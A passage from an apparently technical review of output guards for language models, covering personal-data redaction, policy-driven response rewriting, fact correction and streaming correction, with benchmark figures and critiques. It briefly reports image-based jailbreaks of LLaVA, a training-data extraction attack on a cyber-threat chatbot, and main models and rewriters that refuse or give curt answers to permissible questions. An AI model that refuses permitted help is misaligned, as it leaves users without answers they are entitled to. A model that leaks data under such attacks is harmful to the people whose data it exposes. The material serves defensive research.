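| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.6% | 77% |

Presidio does badly here partly because no pattern can describe a religion or a diagnosis. The two large language models do best, but even Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed almost a quarter of the most sensitive data. Privacy Filter also has trouble identifying where a span starts and ends. Its F1 fell from 51.2% to 17.1% when Vats and colleagues required exact spans, while Claude's fell only to 60.2%.

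A detector can be small if it looks for a limited set of identifiers. Hsu and Berlin's model has 141 million parameters, about a tenth as many as Privacy Filter. They wrote a detailed definition for each of 12 types of identifier and had GPT-5 Mini relabel 1.12 million training examples from 77 datasets using those definitions. One part of the model predicts which types occur anywhere in the text, and another marks each span and its type. The detector keeps a span only if the first part also predicted its type.

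Hsu and Berlin compared it with Privacy Filter and two versions of GLiNER, after setting every detector to raise few false alarms on 100,000 real chatbot conversations. Their model had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons under their own labels and in 9 of 14 under the original ones. It was also two to ten times as fast. But its 12 types don't include names or street addresses, so the shop would need another way to find those.

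### Language models that write out the redacted text

A generative model can redact a draft by rewriting it with placeholders in place of the text to be removed. In *PRvL*, Garza, Kotal and colleagues (2025) compared several such models with an NER model based on BERT, an older and much smaller language model. They trained some of the generative models on pairs of original and redacted texts and others on instructions with worked examples. In a third set-up, the software looked up similar redacted texts and added them to the prompt.

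On 1,000 held-out examples, the best generative model, DeepSeek-Q1 trained on instructions, found 98.1% of the spans, about the same as the BERT model's 98.2%. But DeepSeek-Q1 hid harmless text less often, as 97.3% of its redactions were correct, compared with 90.7% of BERT's. The models that relied on looked-up examples found between 44.3% and 90.0% of the spans.

These high scores didn't carry over to an English dataset from another source. BERT's recall fell to 73.7%, and the three generative models in that test had recall between 68.7% and 77.6%. The generative models were clearly better in Spanish and Italian, where most of BERT's redactions were wrong. Operators should therefore test a redactor on their own drafts before relying on a published score.

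A model that rewrites text can also add to it, which a detector can't do. Garza and colleagues describe a model that turned "Thank you for your interest" into a sentence addressed to a masked name. An operator can prevent such changes by asking the model only for a list of spans and having ordinary software remove them.

### Redacting by rule or by example

Some policies forbid disclosing information that doesn't fit a standard category, such as the terms of a client's contract. *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules Using Instruction Tuning* (Arunagiri, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a redactor that takes its rules in plain language. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to write synthetic documents, rules, redactions and explanations, then trained a smaller model, Phi 3.5, on them. The redactor splits a document into chunks and applies the rule to each one. It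 returns the sensitive spans, the redacted text and a reason for each redaction, which a human reviewer can check.

The redactor removed over 95% of the tokens that humans had removed, and Claude could recover fewer than 10% of the removed tokens from the surrounding text. Arunagiri and colleagues don't state how many documents they tested. A redactor that deleted everything would also do well on both measures. Experts who examined the output judged that the redactor left harmless content alone, but there is no precision figure. Splitting documents into chunks may also cause misses. Arunagiri and colleagues note that the dimensions of a plot of land may be sensitive only in combination with its location, and those two facts could end up in different chunks.

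Another way to set a policy is to show a model a few examples of redaction, without training it. In *CTIGuardian*, Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues (2025) did this for a chatbot trained on reports about cyberattacks. They first attacked the chatbot by giving it the openings of texts from its training data and letting it continue. This leaked 12% to 22% of the sensitive items in the training data, depending on the type of data.

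They then added a classifier that refuses suspicious prompts and a redactor that edits the chatbot's responses. With GPT-4o mini in both roles, no IP or email addresses leaked. Leakage of domain names and port numbers was below 2%, but 5% to 7% of software versions leaked. Mistral-7B was less effective, with about 10% of software versions leaking.

The redactor also removed disguised email addresses that Presidio missed, such as ones with "(at)" and "(dot)" in place of the usual symbols. Presidio missed some even after Batan Arachchige and colleagues had added patterns for common disguises. Their comparison of leakage rates isn't quite fair, though, because they tested Presidio without the classifier that refused suspicious prompts, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from editing. The redactor alone added 1.23 seconds per response with GPT-4o mini.

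### Finding the words behind an unsafe verdict

Most guards, like HaloGuard, predict a verdict without identifying the words responsible. Lek and colleagues designed LLaDA-Guard so that its score can also locate those words. It compares how well the labels "unsafe" and "safe" explain the text:

*s* = log *P*(text | unsafe) − log *P*(text | safe)

The guard classifies the text as unsafe if *s* is positive. If a text is 20 times as likely under the unsafe label as under the safe one, *s* is the natural logarithm of 20, about 3. If safe and unsafe texts are equally common, the probability that this text is unsafe is 20/21, or about 95%. When the guard judges a response, it computes both likelihoods given the user's prompt.

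LLaDA-Guard estimates these likelihoods because it can't calculate them exactly. It builds on LLaDA, a *masked diffusion* model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides. The guard hides a random 15% of the tokens and measures the probability the model gives to the original tokens under each label. It scales the result up to the whole text and averages over three random selections. Lek and colleagues trained the guard on 40,000 labelled examples, both to favour the correct label and to predict the text well under that label.

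To find the words responsible for a high score, the guard hides one token at a time and calculates the score again. This is leave-one-out masking. The importance of token *i* is the drop in the score:

Δ*ᵢ* = *s* − *s*₍₋*ᵢ*₎

Suppose "How do I steal a car?" scores 3.0. Hiding "steal" lowers the score by 3.5, to −0.5, while hiding "car" lowers it by only 0.4, to 2.6. The guard therefore picks "steal" and fills the gap under the safe label, perhaps with "buy". It keeps replacing tokens until a judge accepts the text or the guard reaches its limit on changes.

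Lek and colleagues tested this on user prompts, not responses, and used another guard model, Qwen3Guard 8B, as the judge. They also tried choosing the tokens by attention, a measure of which tokens a model draws on most for its verdict. The table shows the average share of prompts that the judge classified as safe.

| Tokens the guard could change | Leave-one-out masking | LLaDA-Guard's attention | WildGuard's attention |
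|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.6% | 21.3% | 14.0% |
| 2 | 47.9% | 38.0% | 32.9% |
| 3 | 53.3% | 46.4% | 42.4% |
| 4 | 57.1% | 50.7% | 48.9% |
| 5 | 60.7% | 53.0% | 52.1% |

Leave-one-out masking performed best at every limit, and its lead was largest when the guard could change only one token. Results varied widely between datasets. With five changes, the judge accepted 99% of the prompts from XSTest, 55% from ToxicChat and 17% from OpenAI's moderation dataset. These figures average 57.0%, but Lek and colleagues reported an average of 60.7% and don't explain the difference. XSTest consists of short questions in which the hazard often lies in a single verb, so its high rate may not apply to long responses.

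A rewritten prompt can be accepted without being useful. In one of Lek and colleagues' examples, a request for the best ways "to cause the end of the world" became a request for the best ways "to understand the concept of the universe", which is safe but a different question. They measured only whether the judge accepted the new prompt, not how much of the original meaning survived, and they call the experiment a proof of concept.

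The method would also require a lot of computation for long responses. With three random selections for each of two labels, ranking the tokens in a 300-token response would take about 1,800 passes through the model. Leave-one-out masking can also miss a hazard that a text states twice, because hiding one statement leaves the other in place and the score hardly changes.

### What to put in the gap

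Once the guard has a list of spans, replacing them is mostly routine. Privacy Filter reports the position of each span. For example, the address in "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St." starts at character 20. Replacing the name first would shift the address to character 26, because the label for a private person is six characters longer than "Ben Morgan". Software can avoid this by replacing the last span first and working backward. It also has to merge overlapping spans, for example when a detector marks the same number as both a social security number and a tax number.

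The choice of replacement affects what the reader can still understand. The table applies four methods to one invented sentence.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Original | Ana Ruiz has your parcel, but call Ben Cole on 555-0142 if Ana Ruiz is out. |
| Deletion | has your parcel, but call on if is out. |
| Typed placeholders | [NAME] has your parcel, but call [NAME] on [PHONE] if [NAME] is out. |
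| Consistent pseudonyms | Clara Voss has your parcel, but call Luis Hart on 555-0167 if Clara Voss is out. |
| Reversible tokens | [NAME_K4T] has your parcel, but call [NAME_P9D] on [PHONE_X2M] if [NAME_K4T] is out. |

Deletion reveals the least about what was there, but it can ruin the sentence. Typed placeholders keep the grammar clear but don't show which names belong to the same person. Privacy Filter can also use one general label for everything, which hides the type of data but tells the reader even less.

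*Consistent pseudonyms* replace every mention of a person's name with the same invented name, which preserves the relationships between people. To do this well, the guard has to recognise that "Ana" and "Ana Ruiz" are the same person. Pseudonyms are useful in logs and test data but risky in a reply to a customer, who can't tell that the details are false. An invented phone number might belong to a real person, who would get the same kind of unwanted calls as Fernando in Pérez Colomé's report.

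*Reversible tokens* let authorised software restore the original text from a table. Arunagiri and colleagues describe them as useful when data must stay hidden in transit but both ends need it. The shop could replace a customer's own address with a token before sending a question to a rented model, and put the address back into the response. It shouldn't restore another customer's phone number in the same way. The table needs protection because anyone who obtains it can undo the redaction.

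Batan Arachchige and colleagues object to typed placeholders because the placeholders reveal what kind of data was removed and where it was. Their redactor instead rewrites the sentence so that no gap shows. In one of their examples, a request to contact the admin at a particular email address becomes "Please contact the admin for assistance." This reads well, but the user can't tell that an address was removed, whereas a customer who sees [PHONE] can ask staff about the number. With any of these replacements, the reader may still be able to work out the missing information from the rest of the text.

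### One miss can be enough

A guard with high recall per span can still miss at least one span in many texts. If it finds each span with probability *q*, and misses are independent, it finds all *n* spans in a text with probability *qⁿ*. At 98% recall, it fully cleans a text with ten spans about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). At 95% recall, it does so about 60% of the time.

| Recall per span | 5 spans | 10 spans | 25 spans |
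|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.4% | 59.9% | 27.7% |
| 98% | 90.4% | 81.7% | 60.3% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 77.8% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.5% |

Misses aren't independent in practice. A detector that fails to recognise an unusual name may miss it every time it appears, which concentrates the misses in fewer texts. With ten spans per text and 98% recall, the share of fully cleaned texts could be from 80% to 98%, depending on how the misses cluster. The 82% figure, which assumes independent misses, is therefore close to the worst case.

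This affects the decision rule for editing. If the ten spans are copies of the same phone number, one surviving copy causes the full harm, so the removal rate *r* should be 0.82, not 0.98. With *H* = 20 and the shop's other example values, editing is better than blocking at any hazard probability if *r* = 0.98, but only at probabilities below about 19% if *r* = 0.82.

A guard needs to detect a repeated phone number or full name only once in a draft, because it can then use a simple text search to find every exact copy and mask them all.

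Another remedy is to run two detectors and mask whatever either one finds. If each has 95% recall and their misses are independent, together they find 99.75% of the spans and fully clean about 97.5% of texts with ten spans. This also produces more false alarms, and the benefit shrinks if both detectors miss the same things. Adding spaCy to Presidio would not help with names and places, because Presidio already uses it. Qwen would be a better addition, since it found every phone number in Zafar and Nowaczyk's messy texts, while Presidio found only 76.3%. But even Qwen and Presidio together would have found only about 71% of locations if their misses were independent.

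## Rewriting a whole response toward a policy

Redaction works when only a few words of a response are harmful. Suppose, though, that a customer asks the online shop whether a heater with a cracked cable is safe, and the main model drafts: "Yes. Wrap the crack in tape, run the heater on low, and it will be fine overnight." Deleting the part about tape leaves advice to run a damaged heater all night, and deleting all the bad advice leaves nothing. The customer needs a new answer that tells them to unplug the heater and explains how to get a replacement.

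A guard can't cut out tone or framing either. *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an angry parent whose daughter watched YouTube against orders. The draft answer tells the parent to take away the daughter's tablet. No word in it breaks a safety rule, but it ignores the parent's feelings, so under a policy that requires empathy, the guard would have to write a new answer. The rewritten answer acknowledges the anger, suggests talking to the daughter, and offers a way for her to earn the tablet back.

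A rewritten response has to meet the policy and keep whatever was right in the draft. Many rewriting guards were trained on examples that only teach them to meet the policy.

### A detector and a rewriter

*MLLM-Protector* (Pi, Han and colleagues, 2024), an early design, put a harm detector in front of the rewriter. It was designed for models that accept images, because images made those models much easier to trick. Attacks on LLaVA-7B, an open model, succeeded about 12% of the time when the harmful questions were plain text and 61% of the time when a picture contained the key words.

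Pi and colleagues first tried retraining LLaVA on about 60,000 pairs of images and safe answers. The success rate for pictures of words rose slightly, to 64%, and LLaVA's score on GQA, a test of questions about ordinary images, fell from 62.0 to 49.2. They then left LLaVA unchanged and added two smaller models. A detector with 3 billion parameters scores each response for harm. If the score is too high, a "detoxifier" with 7 billion parameters reads the user's text and the harmful response and writes a new one. Pi and colleagues decided against a fixed apology because it would have nothing to do with the question.

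The detoxifier learned from triples of a question, an accepted answer and a rejected answer. ChatGPT wrote some of them, each with one safe and one harmful answer. Others came from SafeRLHF, a public dataset with two model-written answers to each question. The accepted answer was not an edit of the rejected one in either source, so the detoxifier learned what a safe answer looks like but had little chance to learn which parts of a harmful answer to keep.

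The guard cut the success rate of text and image attacks on LLaVA-7B from 38.0% to 8.1%, while the GQA score fell only to 60.8. It did worst on sexual requests that combined a generated image with a caption, where the success rate fell only from 53% to 42%. But a refusal also counts as a defeated attack, and Pi and colleagues say their sample rewrites give reasons for not answering.

The detector also wrongly flagged about 15% of the harmless responses in one validation set. A rewriter behind such a detector will often receive answers that need no change, but the detoxifier's triples did not train it to leave them unchanged.

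### Aligner and learning to copy

Ji and colleagues trained a model, Aligner, to rewrite responses. It needs no detector. It reads the user's question and every draft, then writes the response the user receives, which may be a copy of the draft.

To make the training data, Ji and colleagues collected 27,000 questions and had several open models answer them. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators then revised the answers according to written principles of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, leaving answers that already met the principles unchanged. This gave about 50,000 triples of a question *u*, an original answer *w* and a corrected answer *w*′. The corrections were revisions of the original answers, unlike the detoxifier's accepted answers.

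Aligner assigns a probability *μ*(*w*′ | *u*, *w*) to the corrected answer, given the question and the original. Training minimises the loss

*L* = −average of log *μ*(*w*′ | *u*, *w*).

The probability of a correction is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a correction has three tokens and Aligner gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the product is 0.1 and the loss is 2.3. If training raises them to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the loss falls to 1.0.

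This also improves the combined system of main model and Aligner. The combined system could arrive at *w*′ from many different drafts, so its probability of delivering *w*′ is a sum over all of them. The draft in the training data contributes one term, so the sum is at least as large as that term:

*P*(*w*′ | *u*) ≥ *μ*(*w*′ | *u*, *w*) × *π*(*w* | *u*),

where *π* is the main model's probability of writing the draft. Taking negative logarithms gives

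−log *P*(*w*′ | *u*) ≤ −log *μ*(*w*′ | *u*, *w*) − log *π*(*w* | *u*).

The last term depends only on the main model, so lowering Aligner's loss lowers an upper bound on the loss of the whole system. The trainer needs only the main model's drafts, not its weights, so an operator that rents its main model could train such a guard.

Ji and colleagues first trained Aligner to copy the original answer, then trained it on corrections so that it learned when to change the answer. This warm-up improved the final results, and it helped most with 10,000 or more copying examples.

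Ji and colleagues found a direction in Aligner's internal activations that separates correcting from copying. Adding more of it made Aligner change more of the text, and subtracting it moved Aligner towards a plain copy, with the amount of change varying almost linearly. An operator could in principle use this to make a guard more or less conservative without retraining it, although it controls only how much Aligner changes and not which parts.

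### Results over 11 models

Ji and colleagues ran Aligner on drafts from 11 main models. GPT-4 and human annotators compared each rewrite with its draft, and the score is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. A score of +20% could mean rewrites won 50% of comparisons, lost 30% and tied the rest. It doesn't mean the answers became 20% better. The table gives scores for the 7-billion-parameter Aligner on two sets of 700 risky prompts each.

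| Main model | BeaverTails, helpfulness | BeaverTails, harmlessness | HarmfulQA, helpfulness | HarmfulQA, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +18.6% | +25.8% | +16.3% | +28.0% |
| Claude 2 | +58.4% | +30.3% | +69.4% | +42.1% |
| Alpaca-7B | +34.9% | +47.0% | +38.2% | +70.7% |
| Vicuna-33B | +51.0% | +55.9% | −1.0% | +33.6% |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | +19.9% | +7.4% | −5.7% | +22.1% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | +5.2% | +2.4% | −6.6% | +4.1% |
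| Average of all 11 | +27.6% | +21.2% | +16.1% | +26.4% |

The paper gives two averages for the gain in helpfulness, 68.9% in the abstract and 21.9% in the main text. The lower figure is the relevant one for a guard that corrects risky answers, and it matches the mean of the two helpfulness columns above. The higher figure matches the mean of two other tests, which measure empathy in emotional conversations (82.5%) and reasoning about dialogues (55.2%).

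Helpfulness fell for three main models, all on HarmfulQA. The drop for Vicuna-33B is too small to mean much with 700 prompts. The drops for the two Llama models are larger, but they occurred only with the mid-sized Aligner. With the 2-billion-parameter version, Llama2-70B-Chat gained 21.3% on the same test. The losses may reflect a quirk of the mid-sized Aligner more than a general effect of rewriting.

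Some of the gains came from making overcautious drafts more useful, the reverse of what most operators want a guard to do. Claude 2 often gave very short answers to these prompts, and Aligner more than tripled their average length. GPT-4 also tended to refuse, and Aligner added explanations and warnings. Llama2-70B-Chat's drafts were already long and safe, and Aligner cut their average length by about a quarter and improved them much less.

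Aligner also doesn't take a policy as input. Its principles are fixed in its weights, so the shop couldn't simply give it a new rule about refunds. When Ji and colleagues added instructions to the prompt, asking for more helpfulness improved the rewrites of GPT-4's answers by 21.7% on the same win-minus-loss scale, but asking for more harmlessness improved them by only 0.2%. A later version, Stream Aligner, corrects a response in pieces while the main model is still writing.

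### Asking the main model to revise its own draft

An operator might skip the extra model and ask the main model to criticise and revise its own answer. Ji and colleagues compared Aligner with two ways of doing this without further training. One used prompts from Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic in which a model revises its answers to follow written principles. The other was a similar method called Self-Critique.

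| Main model | Measure | Constitutional AI prompts | Self-Critique | Aligner-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Helpfulness | +20.0% | +26.6% | +17.5% |
| GPT-4 | Harmlessness | +9.7% | +15.3% | +26.9% |
| Alpaca2-7B | Helpfulness | +20.0% | +30.1% | +36.6% |
| Alpaca2-7B | Harmlessness | +24.1% | +14.4% | +58.9% |
| Beaver-7B | Helpfulness | +5.0% | +12.8% | +15.4% |
| Beaver-7B | Harmlessness | +7.7% | −11.6% | +9.0% |
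| Llama2-13B-Chat | Helpfulness | −0.5% | +15.0% | +17.8% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | Harmlessness | +27.4% | +11.1% | +19.5% |

Aligner scored highest in six of the eight rows. Its lead was largest with Alpaca2-7B, a weak model without safety training that was poor at recognising the flaws in its own answers. GPT-4's revisions of its own answers were more helpful than Aligner's but less harmless. Main models have improved greatly since 2024, so self-revision might compare better today.

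Self-revision takes extra compute because it runs the large model again, sometimes several times, while Aligner adds one pass through a small model. But a separate model has to process the whole conversation before it can write anything, which the main model has already done.

### Six correctors inside the main model

The most recent design tries to combine a specialised rewriter with the advantage the main model starts with. It builds on *Aligners* (2024), which describes a "squad" of small rewriters, each for one kind of problem, and inspector models that decide when to use them. The squad produced better answers than Llama-2 chat models on two test sets, but it could handle only the categories it was trained on and required running several extra models.

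Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, turned the inspector and the rewriters into add-ons to the main model. The team, mostly from IBM, built a router and six correctors, which cover profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour, violence and a general category called harm.

Each add-on is an adapter, a small set of extra weights. In the standard method, known as LoRA, the adapter changes a weight matrix *W*₀ to

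*W* = *W*₀ + *AB*,

where *A* is tall and narrow and *B* is short and wide. If *W*₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With *A* 16 columns wide and *B* 16 rows high, the adapter has only 131,072, or 0.8% as many.

When a language model reads a conversation, it stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the same text again. An ordinary LoRA adapter changes how the model processes every token, so it can't use the stored results. Campbell and colleagues used *activated* LoRA, which changes the weights only for tokens after a special phrase, so the stored results for everything before that phrase remain valid.

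After the main model writes a draft, the software adds the router's phrase. The router picks one of the six harms or "no harm". If it picks "no harm", the user gets the draft. Otherwise the software replaces the router's phrase with the matching corrector's phrase, and that corrector writes a new response.

Campbell and colleagues timed this in five-turn conversations on a consumer graphics card. The wait for the first new token stayed constant as the conversation grew. With ordinary LoRA it kept rising, because the model had to process the conversation again for the router and then for the corrector. Campbell and colleagues expect a speed-up of 7 to 20 times, but they take that range from earlier work on activated LoRA and didn't measure it themselves.

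### Does the special training help?

The router's average F1 was above 80%, even when the main model had only 2 billion parameters. Campbell and colleagues also prompted general models to do the same job, but only Gemma, with 12 billion parameters, did about as well, and only on two of the three datasets. The correct labels came from another model, Granite Guardian, so the score measures agreement with that model. All the test drafts came from the unsafe side of the datasets, so the results show little about how often the router would send a good answer to be rewritten.

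The case for the correctors is weaker. Campbell and colleagues asked a judge model whether each correction was better than the original draft on the harm in question. They compared three set-ups built on the same 2-billion-parameter Granite model. The table shows the correction's win rate on SafeRLHF, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as judge.

| Harm | Untrained Granite | Trained corrector alone | Router and correctors |
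|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Profanity | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Sexual content | 93% | 93% | 76% |
| Social bias | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Unethical behaviour | 99% | 100% | 93% |
| Violence | 100% | 100% | 95% |

Untrained Granite did as well as the trained correctors, and the full system did slightly worse than either. The router may have chosen the wrong corrector for some drafts, though Campbell and colleagues don't isolate the cause. Untrained Granite can also reuse its own stored results if the instruction to revise comes after the conversation. On this evidence, an operator whose main model is Granite could get similar corrections at a similar speed by asking it to revise the draft.

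However, the test may be too easy to show a benefit, because a correction that fixes half of the problem still beats the draft, and so does a refusal. The training data may also have limited what the correctors could learn. As with MLLM-Protector, the "corrections" were separate safe answers to the same question. Campbell and colleagues paired every unsafe answer in BeaverTails with every safe answer to the same question, so a corrector could be trained on the same draft with several unrelated targets.

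The design also handles only one harm per response. If a draft insults the customer and recommends a fraudulent refund claim, the router sends it to the corrector for either profanity or unethical behaviour, which may leave the other problem in place. Adding a corrector for a new harm requires retraining the router. And because the adapters need access to the main model's weights, a company that rents a closed model can't use the design unless the provider hosts the adapters.

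### Rewriting for several policies at once

*PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a single rewriter the text of the policies that a draft seems to break. To find those policies, an assessor turns the question and draft into a vector *z* of length 1, and each policy into eight directions in the same 256-dimensional space. A policy's score is the share of the squared length of *z* that lies along its directions. In a three-dimensional example with *z* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), a policy that covers only the first axis scores 0.6² = 0.36, while one that covers the first two scores 1.

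The scores don't have to add up to 1, so a draft can score highly for both fraud and insults. The rewriter receives the question, the draft and the text of the highest-scoring policies. The assessor then judges the new version, and if several attempts fail, the user gets a refusal.

Bei and colleagues tested single rewrites on five datasets. Two judge models scored each rewrite from 1 to 4 on safety, on preserving the draft's legitimate information, and on helping with the safe part of the request. A rewrite counted as good if it scored at least 3 on every measure that applied.

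| Rewriter | Safety | Information kept | Helpfulness | Good rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 2.59 | 3.65 | 2.26 | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 2.92 | 3.67 | 2.46 | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 3.49 | 3.56 | 2.88 | 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, taught by GPT-4o | 3.80 | 3.48 | 2.83 | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained with PolicyMem | 3.98 | 3.50 | 2.84 | 76.8% |

Here training doubled the share of good rewrites from the same small model. The stricter scoring probably explains part of the contrast with the IBM results, because a half-fixed answer no longer counts as a success. Model size also helped, and the untrained 8-billion-parameter model came within eight points of PolicyMem.

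Almost all of PolicyMem's rewrites were safe, but 23% fell short. Most of those must have lost legitimate information or given too little help. The training method may contribute to this. For each draft, the rewriter produced several candidates and learned from the one the assessor was most confident was safe, a choice that did not reward keeping content.

### Rewriting for factual support

A policy may also require that an answer be true. *FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) rewrites answers using evidence from web searches. The system splits an answer into single claims and finds passages relevant to each one. It then builds a graph in which each link records whether a passage supports or contradicts a claim, and how strongly. It uses the graph to calculate the probability that each claim is true.

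Claims that score above 0.5 count as true, and those below count as false. A claim at exactly 0.5 counts as unverified because the evidence points neither way. The rewriter receives the draft, the false claims with the evidence about them, and a list of unverified claims to remove. The system keeps the new version only if a larger share of its claims has support than in the draft.

In explanatory answers to everyday questions, the share of supported claims rose from 78% to 97% with Llama 3.3 and from 62% to 84% with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The evaluation used the same kind of graph as the corrections, so these figures probably overstate the system's performance. People who checked 30 of its rewrites found that it had corrected 67.4% of the false claims but preserved only 60.9% of the correct ones. It lost 27.7% of the correct claims, and the rest were partly preserved or impossible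 to judge.

In the earlier decision rule, *r* is about 0.67 and *k* about 0.61. Their sum is 1.28, so the system beats random deletion, but by much less than the automatic scores suggest. It would be a poor choice for answers that are already mostly right.

Other correctors had more trouble with accurate answers. On history questions where most claims already had support, the relative change in precision was −0.49 when gpt-oss-120b corrected answers from its own knowledge. That would lower an answer's precision from 90% to about 55%. FactCorrector left precision on these questions unchanged or slightly higher with all four models tested.

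Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also gave the correctors 100 claims that were already true, and a judge checked whether the results kept their original meaning. When three models worked from their own knowledge, only 17% to 30% of the results did. When the models worked only from passages retrieved for the question as a whole, 6% to 13% did. With FactCorrector, which looks for evidence on each claim, the range was 60% to 87%, so even at best it changed the meaning of about one true claim in eight.

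FactCorrector requires a lot of computation because a language model compares every claim with every passage, so ten claims and 30 passages require about 300 comparisons. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also trained a small model to make the correction in one call, but its gains were smaller, especially on answers from gpt-oss-120b.

### How rewrites go wrong

A rewriter can satisfy most safety tests by turning an answer into a refusal. If the shop's guard replaced the draft about the heater with "Sorry, I can't advise on electrical safety", a safety judge would approve because the dangerous advice was gone, but the customer might still plug the heater in. Bei and colleagues' judges would give that reply the lowest score for helpfulness, because safe help was possible.

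Rewriters also add statements that nobody has checked. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, a user reports building a shelf from odd parts. The draft included an offer to help with any concerns about stability. Aligner's version included the assurance "I'm sure your shelf will be sturdy and functional", although neither model had any information about how the user had built it. Copying from the draft limits this risk. Aligner left GPT-4's score on a mathematics benchmark almost unchanged.

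Rewriting can remove the most important part of a response. Another user told Llama2-70B-Chat that their dog had soiled the floor for the first time in ages. The draft response mentioned that the dog might be sick. Aligner rewrote it to express sympathy, describe the cause as "not necessarily sickness", and suggest staying calm. The new version was kinder but gave the owner less reason to call a vet.

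An operator can protect some details with the reversible tokens used in redaction. The shop's software could replace the delivery date and order number with tokens before rewriting. The rewriter then couldn't change Thursday to Tuesday, and the software would detect a dropped token. This works for dates, prices and names, but not for the warning about the dog, which has no fixed form for software to look for.

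## Editing a response while it is being generated

Most chat systems stream their answers, showing the text while the main model is still writing it. If the online shop does this, a customer may read another customer's phone number before a guard can mask it. The software could then delete the number from the screen, but the customer may already have copied it, and a program that receives the stream may have saved it or read it aloud.

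The shop could buffer the whole answer until the guard has finished. It could also hold back only the newest words, or correct each sentence before the main model writes the next one. The last option is to rewind, throwing away the newest text and generating it again.

### How long the customer waits

Suppose an answer has 500 words in 25 sentences, and the main model writes 10 words (about 13 tokens) a second. A small correcting model writes four times as fast, and its output goes straight to the screen. The guard holds back a window of 30 words. The table does not include the time the guard needs to check text.

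| Method | First words appear after | Answer is complete after |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 0 s | 50 s |
| Buffer everything, then check | 50 s | 50 s |
| Buffer everything, then rewrite | 50 s | 62.5 s |
| Hold back 30 words | 3 s | 50 s |
| Correct each sentence | 2 s | 62.5 s |
| Hold back 30 words, rewind once midway | 3 s | 53 s |
| Hold back 30 words, rewind five times midway | 3 s | 65 s |

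A window delays the start of the response by three seconds but barely delays the end, because the software releases the last 30 words as soon as the main model stops. Correcting one sentence at a time takes as long overall as rewriting the finished answer, but the customer can start reading 48 seconds earlier. Aligner and the IBM router both have to wait for the whole draft, and the router then adds a short delay.

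### Masking inside a short window

A phone number may reach the guard in pieces, such as "555", "-01" and "42", none of which matches the pattern for a phone number on its own. The guard has to hold the first piece until the number is complete or the next characters rule out a match. For identifiers with a fixed format, the guard only needs to hold a few dozen characters.

Other personal data needs a longer window. OpenAI's Privacy Filter misses more personal data when the surrounding text doesn't indicate what the data is. That context may come after the data, so a guard that releases the data first can't use it.

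Streaming also makes it harder to mask every copy of a name that the guard has recognised once, because the guard can edit only the copies that are still in the window or haven't arrived yet.

### Correcting each sentence

*Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) adapts Aligner to work on one sentence at a time. The main model writes a sentence, and a small model reads it along with the user's question and the answer so far. The small model copies the sentence if it is good and rewrites it if it isn't. The main model then continues from the corrected text as if it had written that text itself.

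Editing a response while it is being generated can change the direction of the answer. If the shop's model begins its reply about the cracked heater cable with "Yes", the small model can change this to "No, unplug it", and the main model will probably go on to explain how to get a replacement. Editing also stops errors from spreading. In one training example, the main model converts a number from base 12 and gets 2,989. The corrected sentence gives the right value, 2,485, which the rest of the solution can build on.

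The training loss has the same form as Aligner's, but the small model learns to predict a corrected sentence instead of a corrected answer. GPT-4 and two large open models wrote the corrections, following the rule "Rewrite the bad, improve the neutral, and keep the good."

Lou and colleagues tested a 2-billion-parameter corrector on Llama2-70B-Chat, using the same win-minus-loss score as Ji and colleagues. Each correction round corrects one sentence, and the table gives scores for selected numbers of rounds.

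| Correction rounds | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +63.2% | −29.2% |
| 3 | +76.1% | +9.7% |
| 5 | +62.7% | −13.0% |
| 7 | +41.2% | +36.0% |
| 10 | +9.9% | +22.2% |
| Aligner, whole answer | +21.3% | +7.2% |

The paper's headline gains, 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness, come from round seven. Before then, harmlessness was worse than without a corrector except in round three. Lou and colleagues attribute the fall in helpfulness in later rounds to wordy answers and the swings to unstable evaluation. Small samples may also have caused the swings. The test set had 700 prompts, but at least some of the scores must come from fewer comparisons. One score is 22.2%, and with 700 comparisons, 155 net wins would round to 22.1% and 156 to 22.3%.

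Every sentence goes through the corrector, so the shop runs it even when nothing needs to change. Lou and colleagues don't report what share of sentences the corrector rewrote. They report that users wait ten times as long for the first token with Aligner, which is about what the arithmetic above would give for a ten-sentence answer.

### Rewinding

A language model normally can't take back a token, so one bad choice can lead to more. *RAIN* (2023) was an early attempt to let a model backtrack without retraining it. It treats possible continuations as branches of a tree, with each node a short run of tokens. The model scores its own text, and if the score is too low, the software returns to an earlier node and tries another branch. In the published version, Li et al. (2024) reported that this raised the share of harmless answers from LLaMA 30B from 82% to 97% without making the answers less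 helpful.

RAIN's search is slow. Si, Li and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* but left it out of their experiments because it took much longer to run than the other methods, so they have no measurements of its safety or speed. The slowest method they did time, ROSE, took 19.31 seconds per response, compared with 8.62 seconds for the unmodified model, and RAIN presumably takes longer. ROSE is slower than the unmodified model because, for every token, it also computes what the model would write under a bad instruction and steers away from that.

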